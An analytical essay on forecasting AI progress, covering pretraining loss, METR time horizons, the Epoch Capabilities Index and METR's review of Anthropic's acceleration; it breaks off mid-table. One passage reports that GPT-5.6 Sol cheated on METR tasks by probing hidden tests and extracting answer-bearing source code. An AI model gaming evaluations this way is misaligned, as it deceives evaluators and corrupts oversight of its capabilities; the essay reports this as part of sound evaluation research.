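Zhao, Tan and colleagues say it is extremely challenging to measure how far a question lies from a leading model's training data, because developers don't disclose that data. A test that looks unfamiliar to a researcher may resemble material in a dataset the developer bought, or in games it generated for reinforcement learning. The training data also changes with each release, so when a new model passes a test that its predecessor failed, it may generalise better, or its developer may have added similar examples.

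Even with a full list of the training data, researchers could not always tell whether it reaches a given problem, because they have no agreed way to measure how far a problem is from a body of text. A Brainfuck program for sorting a list is far from most training data in its symbols but very close in its algorithm. Total variation distance does not solve this, since by that measure a question with one changed number is as new as a question from an unknown branch of mathematics.

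Outsiders rely on four substitutes:

| Method | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Newly written questions | Memory of those questions | Heavy practice on questions of the same kind |
| Private test sets | Training on the published test | Training on the same format, once the format is public |
| Contamination checks | Exact or near copies | Paraphrases, translations and privately generated material |
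| Models with open data | Hidden training data | Different behaviour in larger models |

Newly written questions are the easiest to use, but they go out of date once published. For this reason, Yang included recent contest problems, some of which appeared after every model in the comparison. A new set such as GSM1k can expose memorised answers, but a good score on it could come from either general skill in mathematics or practice on thousands of similar problems.

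A private test set stays useful longer if its owner can keep the questions away from developers. The winning ARC-AGI-2 system ran without internet access, according to the winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, so the benchmark's puzzles could stay on the organisers' machines. Testing a closed model, however, usually means sending the questions to the company that made it. Private sets also require everyone else to trust their owners, who may have chosen an unrepresentative sample. The best private sets for this purpose, like Witness, use a format that no developer has had a reason to train on.

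Researchers with access to a model's training text can check for contamination by searching it for the test questions. Those without access can compare the model's scores on original and altered questions, or look for suspiciously high confidence in the original wording. A clean result does not rule out contamination. For example, a developer who rewrites a benchmark's questions before training on them would pass most searches.

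Open data gives researchers the most certainty about what a model has seen. They can search the entire collection, remove part of it and train again. However, the openly documented models in the scaling studies had at most tens of billions of parameters, and many had far fewer. A private test in a new format is more informative about what GPT-6 Astra can do with an unfamiliar problem, but open data is much better for studying why models generalise at all.

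### An experiment that could decide between the explanations

The third view predicts what happens when training data is missing, so the direct test is to remove some of that data. A developer would train two models with the same compute, one on its full training data and the other on the same data without anything on a chosen skill, such as a family of programming languages or a branch of mathematics. The developer would have to remove the relevant web pages, expert examples and reinforcement learning tasks, and replace them with unrelated material so that both models trained for equally long. Both models would then attempt newly written problems that require the skill, with the same tools and instructions.

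Repeating this at several model sizes would show forecasters whether scale can make up for missing data. If the gap between the two models shrinks steadily as they grow, larger models are replacing specific data with general ability, and forecasts can rely less on knowing what a company will train on. If the gap stays the same, the third view is right about that skill. The developer could also add the missing material back a little at a time and record how many examples the second model needs to catch up. This would measure sample efficiency directly instead of inferring it from a comparison with teenagers.

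A related experiment could test whether models find new methods. A developer would train a model only on text from before a certain date, then give it a problem that mathematicians later solved with a technique unknown before that date. The developer would need to filter the text carefully, since a single later summary could reveal the technique.

At least one of the removed skills should be one without checkable answers, such as negotiating a contract, and experts should judge the results without knowing which model produced them. Groups with open data can already run small versions of this experiment. Only the leading developers can run it at the scale where the disagreement matters, and they would have to pay for a second large training run to produce a model they expect to be worse.

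## Does pretraining loss show what a finished model can do?

Every developer measures pretraining loss, and in late 2026 two published theirs. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki released OpenAI's losses from GPT-3.5 onwards and argued that loss accounts for most of a model's intelligence. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, released Anthropic's losses and argued that much of what a finished model can do doesn't show up in its loss. Both men want developers to agree on limits to how fast they advance, but they disagree about whether loss should define those limits. Their exchange is also the best public test so far of whether loss can forecast ability, because outsiders had rarely seen both a loss and a score for the same leading model.

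### The case for loss

In his post for OpenAI, Pachocki describes a language model as a compressor. A program that predicts text well can store it in less space, because a token it gave probability p takes up −log₂ p bits. OpenAI's code would take up about 1.43 bits per token at GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99, and about 1.10 at a loss of 0.76. Pachocki thinks that pretraining creates nearly all of a model's intelligence and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly bring out abilities the model already has. He also expects loss to stay informative for longer than any benchmark, because models saturate benchmarks within a few years.

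His evidence is a list of what models could do as their loss fell:

| Loss on OpenAI's internal code | Model | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Models from 2026 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A later upgrade | A series of solutions to open mathematical problems |
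| 0.68 to 0.70 | None yet | Further transformative abilities, which he can't name |

The mathematical results impressed Pachocki most. OpenAI's researchers had been giving their models open problems for more than a year, and after the upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76, the models produced one solution after another. He thinks the same could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027.

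He forecasts new abilities without saying which ones, and writes that OpenAI may not even be testing for them. He filled in every row but the last after the models existed, and he says nobody could have known beforehand which ability would go with which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom thezvi quotes, made the same point more bluntly. A forecast of unnamed abilities is also very hard to get wrong, because almost any striking result from a model with a loss of 0.69 would seem to confirm it.

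The link between a loss of 0.76 and mathematics is weaker than the list suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, and Microsoft puts that model's loss at roughly 0.82. Some ability to solve open problems therefore existed before loss reached 0.76, and the upgrade may have turned an occasional success into a regular one. More generally, Thezvi argues that the timing alone can't show that lower loss caused the results, because almost everything else about these models also improved in the months when loss fell and mathematics improved.

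### Equal losses and unequal scores

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares both companies' losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a report by a Chinese technology publication, gives the fullest account of the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
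| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The Claude losses are much lower only because Anthropic uses different text and different units.

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose by 27 points to 176.4 while the loss fell by 0.141 to 0.761. A forecaster using only the losses would have expected almost no progress in the first period and a great deal in the second. Thezvi notes that GPT-5.2's loss was little better than GPT-4's, although OpenAI released it almost three years later.

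The jump from o1 to o3 also appears in Epoch AI's scores on the original index, about 142.7 for o1 and about 147.1 for o3, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic's index favouring Anthropic's argument. Comparisons between the two companies' models are less reliable than comparisons within one company, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the form available to the public.

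GPT-4.5 is weaker evidence than its frequent mention in news reports suggests. Reports cite it because a limit based on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3. But GPT-4.5 was a larger model without the long-reasoning training that o1 and o3 received, so the natural comparison is with GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher, as Pachocki would expect. The comparison with o3 shows, as the row for o1 already did, that reinforcement learning can outweigh a difference in loss of this size.

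Pachocki would not dispute these figures. He counts it as a weakness of the measure that long reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan thinks loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". On this view, a developer who knows a base model's loss knows roughly the least that competent post-training will achieve, but not the most, which is what matters to somebody worried about dangerous abilities.

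### How well loss tracked the 2026 Claude models

Kaplan's figures for older models make loss look nearly useless. His figures for recent ones, including three internal models, make it look rather good. 机器之心 gives these values:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
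| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

These seven models make 21 pairs, and in 20 of them the model with the lower loss has the higher score. The exception is the August model, which scores slightly below Opus 5.5. One can also hide the last row and try to predict it. A straight line fitted to the first six models gives

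score = 176.5 + 515 × (0.2412 − loss)

and for a loss of 0.225 this predicts 184.8, which is 1.5 points below the actual score. That is a good forecast, although a forecaster who ignored loss and simply extended the rise of the preceding months would also have expected a higher score.

The same line fits older models badly. It predicts a score of 157 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a loss of 0.279 and scored 140.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same loss and scored 130. Anthropic's models scored much higher at a given loss in 2026 than in 2024, presumably because the company's post-training had improved. So loss can be a useful guide from one model to the next while the rest of the training process changes slowly, but it is a poor guide over two years. Even for the next model, a forecaster has to know that model's loss, which usually means working at the company.

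OpenAI's recent figures are harder to explain. 机器之心 reports that METR found OpenAI's loss had been falling roughly 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026 than before, with no comparable speed-up in OpenAI's scores on the capabilities index. Perhaps each reduction in loss now brings less ability, or perhaps gains from reinforcement learning slowed just as pretraining improved. The index may also miss the abilities Pachocki has in mind, since solving a famous conjecture doesn't raise a score on a fixed set of benchmarks. The published data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

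Even so, loss is a better guide than training compute. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that led the field, with less than 10^26 FLOP each. That limit is about 170 times Chinchilla's 2022 budget, and outsiders had generally assumed the models used more. Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains to better algorithms. Better pretraining algorithms can lower loss without more compute, so an outsider who estimates a model's abilities from the size of its developer's data centres can now be badly wrong. Compute still matters for a company as a whole, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

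### Comparing losses between companies

Anthropic's 0.237 and OpenAI's 0.761 can't be ranked. Much of the problem comes from tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a file of 1,000 bytes, and the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 200 over the whole file. One company's tokenizer splits the file into 250 tokens and the other's into 200:

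200 / 250 = 0.80 per token  
200 / 200 = 1.00 per token

The second model looks much worse for no reason except that its tokens are longer. Dividing by the number of bytes removes the difference, and dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits:

bits per byte = 200 / (1,000 × ln 2) = 0.29 for both models

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggested that companies may have to report bits per byte for this reason. Microsoft avoided the problem by getting OpenAI's permission to test its base model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's evaluation set with the same tokenizer. The loss was 0.819, thezvi reports, and Microsoft says this is close to the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. It is the only published figure that allows a direct comparison between two companies' losses. It could also become a useful test of Pachocki's view that loss determines what post-training can bring out. If he is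 right, a finished version of MAI-2 with comparable reinforcement learning should be about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Tokenizers may also have distorted OpenAI's own curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer, and GPT-4o used a newer one with a larger vocabulary. Some readers suspect that OpenAI did not correct for the change. If so, longer tokens would have raised GPT-4o's loss and hidden some of its progress over GPT-4. If GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 all used the newer tokenizer, the change would not affect Kaplan's comparison of them.

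Even with a common tokenizer, loss depends on the test text. OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of company code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Code covers only part of what a model learns. Pachocki accepts that loss on code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. For newer models, it could overstate general progress. Lourie and colleagues found that training on a collection with a lot of code lowered loss on programming languages without making models better at conversation. METR's comparison seems to show that OpenAI's loss on code fell faster than its models' general ability grew. This would happen if OpenAI put more code into its 2026 training data, but only OpenAI knows whether it did.

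The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve, nearly flat for years and then steep, is a measurement artefact. Thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and adds that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. Anthropic's curve is some evidence against Ord's worry. Anthropic's loss was also flat from June 2024 to February 2025, then fell from 0.279 to 0.250 over the next 14 months and to 0.225 in the seven months after that. A flaw specific to OpenAI's snapshot would not produce a similar pattern at Anthropic, though a change that both companies made, such as training on much more code, could.

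Nobody knows the floor of the loss either. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence. How large the step from 0.76 to 0.69 is therefore depends on where the floor lies:

| Assumed floor | Avoidable loss at 0.76 | Avoidable loss at 0.69 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 15% |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 44% |

The fall in loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about as large in absolute terms, 0.08, but it removed only 12% of the avoidable loss under the first assumption and 21% under the second. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI's next step resembles that one or is far bigger. Even OpenAI would have to estimate the loss floor by extending a fitted curve beyond its data.

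In response to Pachocki, Google DeepMind researchers pointed out that a low loss does not guarantee true answers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Training text contains mistakes, and a good predictor learns to predict those too.

These problems would get worse if a legal or voluntary limit were based on loss, because developers would then have a reason to report a high loss. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan lists several ways to raise the reported loss that need not weaken the finished model. A developer could end pretraining before fully lowering the learning rate, train partly on an objective other than next-token prediction, or test the model on text formatted differently from its training text. The first of these accidentally distorted Kaplan's own 2020 study. A developer could also move ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning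 stage, after the official measurement. The company wouldn't lose customers by doing any of this, because customers don't choose a model for its pretraining loss. But it could lower its score on the capabilities index only by releasing a worse product or lying about it.

### Experiments with the same training data

Controlled studies support Pachocki more than Kaplan's table does. Du and colleagues trained models of very different sizes on the same mixture of text and found that models with equal loss had roughly equal scores. A 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, described in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that models with the same loss had the same abilities even when they differed in size, architecture, training settings and tokenizer, as long as they had the same pretraining data.

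That condition explains much of the disagreement. Companies change their data with every generation and don't release base models without post-training, so there is no reason to expect the equality to hold for their products. Kaplan's figures are consistent with the controlled studies, because they show what happens when a developer takes base models with nearly equal losses and trains them further in different ways.

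Even where the equality holds, it lets a forecaster predict abilities only at losses that earlier models have already reached. A developer who finds a cheaper way to reach a loss of 0.80 on the same data can expect the new model to have the same abilities as its earlier model at 0.80. No earlier model has reached 0.69, so the developer cannot predict abilities at that loss in the same way. The equality is therefore compatible with the second view, that abilities arrive without warning, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues' result applies equally to abilities that nobody could have named in advance.

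A forecaster also has to predict the future model's loss, and small experiments can do that only if they are run very carefully. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When the researchers tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 they found a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one. Lowering the learning rate properly at the end of each run cut the prediction error by 98%. The researchers conclude that scaling laws hold even for tiny models but that extrapolating them compounds small errors. They limit their advice to cases where the data stay fixed, whereas a company planning its next model usually intends to improve the data too.

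### Whether reinforcement learning has its own scaling law

Kaplan's objection would be much weaker if gains from reinforcement learning followed a curve as regular as the one for pretraining. A forecaster could then predict the base model from its loss and add the expected gain from reinforcement learning to predict the finished model. The curve would have to relate ability to the compute spent on reinforcement learning, for a base model of known quality. Nobody can fit such a curve from the two companies' figures, which show large gains in scores for o1, o3 and the three Sonnets but don't include the compute spent on reinforcement learning.

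Trends over time are the nearest public substitute. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best scores on the capabilities index rose in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such training. The steady rise is encouraging for forecasters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because developers put most of their effort into reasoning models in those years and the others may have improved slowly for lack of attention. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that faster growth on the index roughly coincided with the shift to reinforcement learning, but it dates the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. The trend also depends on how quickly companies raise their spending. If reinforcement learning needs ten times more compute for each equal gain,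 progress will slow as soon as budgets stop growing that fast.

Recent papers on small open models give reason to expect scores to level off as compute increases. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, adding compute without new problems soon brought almost no further gain in the average score. A formula based only on compute would not have predicted this, so a useful formula would also need a term for the supply and difficulty of problems, much as Hoffmann and colleagues' formula has one for training text.

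The ceiling on a finished model's abilities may depend on pretraining. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues and by Yang, reinforcement learning mostly made models more consistent on problems they could already solve. If this holds for large models, a base model that can solve 80% of a set of problems at least occasionally would approach 80% accuracy with more reinforcement learning, and further progress would require a better base model. Loss would be a guide to the ceiling, and the amount of compute used for reinforcement learning would determine how close the finished model gets to it. This is a more precise version of Pachocki's claim that later training brings out what pretraining created. It also fits Kaplan's figures, in which GPT-4o is far below the ceiling for its loss and o3 is closer.

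Even if this is right, loss has a serious weakness as a forecast. On this account, a base model with GPT-4o's loss already had the potential for much of what o3 could do, and OpenAI needed about a year to bring it out. Someone who knew the exact loss in 2024 could not have used it to work out how high the ceiling was or when OpenAI would get near it. And if reinforcement learning on very many increasingly hard problems can raise the ceiling itself, as some of the experiments with artificial tasks suggest, then even the more precise version of the claim is wrong. Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning. That shift would test at full scale whether reinforcement learning can raise the ceiling, but it would also make loss a worse guide in the meantime.

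### Data that would settle the dispute

The most useful experiment would vary pretraining and reinforcement learning separately. A developer could take four base models with clearly different losses and train copies of each with different amounts of the same reinforcement learning, from none to a great deal. If the models rank in the same order at every amount and approach different ceilings, loss deserves most of the weight Pachocki gives it. If a weaker base model with heavy training catches up with stronger ones and keeps improving, Kaplan is right, and no measurement taken before post-training can establish an upper limit on what the finished model will do. The developer should record how often each model solves each problem in hundreds of attempts, as well as its average score, because otherwise an increase in consistency would look like a new ability. Leading companies probably have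 some of these results already, because they have to decide how to divide their compute between the two stages.

Comparing companies would require each to report bits per byte on the same texts, which an outside body would hold so that nobody could train on them. The texts should include ordinary prose, mathematics and several languages as well as code. If the steep drop in 2026 appears in all of them, Ord's worry is largely answered. If it appears mainly in code, OpenAI's curve exaggerates how fast its models have improved in general.

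Pachocki's list of thresholds could also be tested on earlier copies of a model. Developers save copies during pretraining, so OpenAI could give those with losses of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.76 the same post-training and try them on the same open problems. If success rose steadily as loss fell, that would mean the mathematical results were foreseeable from models OpenAI already had. If success stayed low and then rose suddenly near 0.76, that would support his account of an abrupt change, though the abilities of models with losses from 0.68 to 0.70 would remain just as hard to describe.

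According to 机器之心, OpenAI had an internal model with a loss of 0.732 in November, almost halfway from 0.761 to the top of Pachocki's range. Testing the forecast requires a prediction written in advance. Before post-training the model that reaches 0.70, OpenAI could publish the scores it expects on named benchmarks, a list of tasks that current models fail and the new one should manage, and a description of what would count as a transformative ability. It did something similar for GPT-4's programming scores in 2023.

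## Is progress steady, slowing or speeding up?

Few people outside the companies will see the next model's loss before they see the model, so most forecasts extend trends in what released models can do. The result depends heavily on the slope. Suppose that the best model completes tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. If that length doubles every seven months, it will reach about 130 hours in two years, or roughly three weeks of full-time work. If it doubles every four months, it will reach about 770 hours, or more than four months of work:

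12 × 2^(24/7) = 129 hours  
12 × 2^(24/4) = 768 hours

Progress counts as steady here if the time horizon keeps doubling at the same rate, or if a capabilities index gains the same number of points each year. Steady progress can still feel like acceleration to users, because the sixth doubling of the time horizon adds 32 times as many hours as the first.

### How METR builds the time horizon

METR starts with more than a hundred tasks of very different lengths. The shortest are 66 single steps of a software developer's work, which take a person 1 to 30 seconds, according to Second Thoughts. The longest include machine learning research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

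To measure how long each task takes a human, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates instead.

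A model then gets a set of tools and attempts every task six times, which makes about 1,000 runs. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. One way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50% whatever the value of k.

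Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points give k = 0.585, and the rest of the curve follows:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 72% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
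| 16 hours | 33% |

The curve is very flat, so a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. If Opus 4.5 had completed 60% of 4-hour-49-minute tasks instead of 50%, a curve with the same k would have put its horizon at 9 hours 38 minutes, twice as long.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on two-hour tasks about half the time overall, but its chance of success varies widely from task to task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user's results therefore depend as much on which tasks they have as on how long those tasks are. The human times are also for people new to the project, such as freelancers, and an employee who already knows the code would often finish sooner.

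### What happens when the long tasks run out

METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this result did a lot to create an impression of accelerating progress, but METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The suite had only 19 software engineering tasks that take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. With so few tasks, a couple of lucky or unlucky results can shift the estimate by hours, and once a model solves nearly all of them, the data can show only that its horizon is long.

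This uncertainty can affect a forecast more than the doubling time does. The table projects Opus 4.6's horizon two years ahead, starting from the middle and each end of METR's interval.

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 54 hours | 320 hours |
| 12 hours | 129 hours | 768 hours |
| 66 hours | 711 hours | 4,224 hours |

The choice of doubling time changes the answer sixfold, and the choice of starting point changes it thirteenfold. It would take nearly three years for the difference between the two doubling times to matter more than the uncertainty about a single model in February 2026. This uncertainty has less effect on a trend fitted to many models, because errors in single estimates partly cancel. But a claim that progress has just sped up or slowed usually rests on the last two or three estimates, which are the least certain.

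Changing the tasks also changes the measured rate of progress. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The measured ratio of GPT-5 to GPT-4 therefore grew by a factor of 2.4 to 3.6, although neither model had changed. METR notes that the new doubling time lies within the old one's confidence interval, which is reassuring about the broad trend. But a modest acceleration would be hard to detect, because changing the tasks has an effect of about the same size.

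By June, cheating had become a bigger problem than the shortage of tasks. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

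| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The first figure would mean no progress since Opus 4.6, and the last would mean a more than twentyfold improvement in four months. METR normally uses the first rule but considers none of the three numbers robust. It relied partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. This is a sensible way to assess one model's dangers, but it makes the judgement useless as evidence about whether the trend is continuing.

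METR has since relied on other tests as well. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days. One was a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, which a figure in hours measures only indirectly.

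The November update by Kinniment and colleagues gave a working-week horizon and a 3.6-month doubling time, and its title says that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Extending Opus 4.6's 12 hours by nine months gives about 29 hours at the old seven-month doubling time and 68 hours at the new one. The reported horizon, a working week of 40 hours, lies between the two. This comparison is crude because the tasks changed and the 12 hours could have been as low as 5 or as high as 66. METR's fit to many models deserves more weight. Still, the faster trend is much better supported than the exact figure of 3.6 months.

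### How the capabilities index combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't need human times. It uses item response theory, which exam boards developed to compare students who took different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, from all the available scores. The relationship between them is another S-shaped curve:

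predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, a, describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fitting procedure finds the values of C, D and a that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

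The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect them. Take two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.1, and three models:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 50% | not tested |
| Model Q | 88% | 27% |
| Model R | not tested | 50% |

Model Q scored 88% on the easy benchmark, which places it 20 points above that benchmark's difficulty, and 27% on the hard one, which places it 10 points below. The hard benchmark is therefore 30 points more difficult than the easy one. Model P is level with the easy benchmark and model R with the hard one, so R is 30 points more capable than P. New benchmarks can join the index and saturated ones can drop out without breaking the series, so the index avoids the problem that makes single benchmarks poor for tracking long-term trends.

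These calculations produce only differences between models, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Anthropic's internal model from November 2026 scored 186.3 on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The AECI includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with ECI scores.

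One weakness is the assumption that models differ along a single scale. A single number can't show that some puzzles are trivial for people but very hard for models, or that some models are unusually good at code for their general level. Lewis's objection to the units of such scales is more serious for questions about speed, because the size of a point depends on the shape of the curve and on which benchmarks exist. If researchers mostly write new benchmarks in fields where developers are already concentrating their training, scores on the index could rise faster without any change in the underlying pace of progress.

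*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper that describes the method, nevertheless proposes using it to detect a rapid acceleration, such as might occur if AI automated AI research. The index is better suited to detecting acceleration than to measuring the gap in capability between generations of models, because slow changes in the choice of benchmarks are less likely to explain a sudden bend in the trend.

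### The acceleration of 2024

Growth in the index's best score sped up well before AI did much research. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, after which the score grew almost twice as fast as in the two years before. METR's time horizon showed a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

In a second analysis, Epoch AI compared four measures from 2023 onwards. The index, the logarithm of the time horizon and a combination of mathematics benchmarks showed strong evidence of acceleration. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML, did not. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, fitted the three accelerating measures best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

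The agreement among the three measures is less convincing than it seems, because all three depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best, and so could share the same distortion. WeirdML, the exception, is also a programming benchmark, so the disagreement isn't simply between technical and other work. Still, a real acceleration in 2024 is the most likely explanation, because a new training method arrived at about the right time and there is an obvious way it could have raised these scores.

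Progress can speed up once, when a developer finds a better method, and then continue steadily at the higher rate. This differs from continuing acceleration, in which each generation of models speeds up work on the next. Epoch AI found that several curves fitted any single measure about equally well, so the data up to 2025 could not rule out either pattern.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

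METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. It had unreleased models' scores, measures of training compute and about 15 interviews with staff, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Anthropic's AECI scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, quotes METR as saying that the company appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR's overall judgement, as quoted by thezvi, is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times, a wider range than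 the confidence interval.

METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI itself causes about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The simplest way to apply this is to the part of the rate above 1:

extra speed = 1.9 − 1 = 0.9  
part due to AI = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72  
rate without that part = 1.9 − 0.72 = 1.18

On this reading, Anthropic would have progressed only about 18% faster than before if its researchers had worked without the extra help. METR adds that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so the 80% applies to the end of the period, not the whole year.

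Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR's report, said that internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI. METR found that the total pace had nearly doubled. These findings are mostly consistent if AI accounts for 80% of the increase, because AI's contribution alone would then raise the pace to only about 1.7 times its earlier rate.

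METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had Anthropic's compute figures for many areas of training, so it could check whether compute began to grow faster when the scores did. Steady growth in compute can help explain the earlier rate of progress, but it can't easily explain why that rate doubled. McCandlish's disclosure about the training compute of the 2026 Claude models fits this conclusion.

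Removing compute as an explanation doesn't establish that AI was responsible, since Anthropic could also have hired better researchers or found a good idea. METR relied partly on interviews and surveys for this step. In informal polls on Slack, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people gave little thought to their answers and because one person's speed isn't the company's. Suppose that programming takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it 12 times faster:

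new project time = 0.60 + 0.40/12 = 0.63  
speed-up of the whole project = 1/0.63 = 1.6

Very large gains at one stage can therefore coexist with a modest gain overall. Staff also told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assistance and less from fully autonomous work, which makes a figure near 2 more plausible than one near 12.

METR cautions that its figure covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and that progress on messier work may have been slower. Chan and Huamani also report that the records may understate Anthropic's earlier progress. But according to Infobae, METR also says that automating more research tasks could raise the rate further.

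The acceleration is a ratio, so it depends heavily on the baseline. METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic now gains 29 points a year, the acceleration is 1.9 relative to an earlier rate of 15, but only 1.45 relative to a more typical rate of 20. The worry about a slow baseline is less serious because 2024 and 2025 were fast years for the industry by the standards of the index, though Anthropic could still have been slower than the industry.

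Where one places the break matters even more. In April 2026, after testing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted its own scores in two ways:

| Last model before the change in trend | Earlier rate (points a year) | Later rate (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
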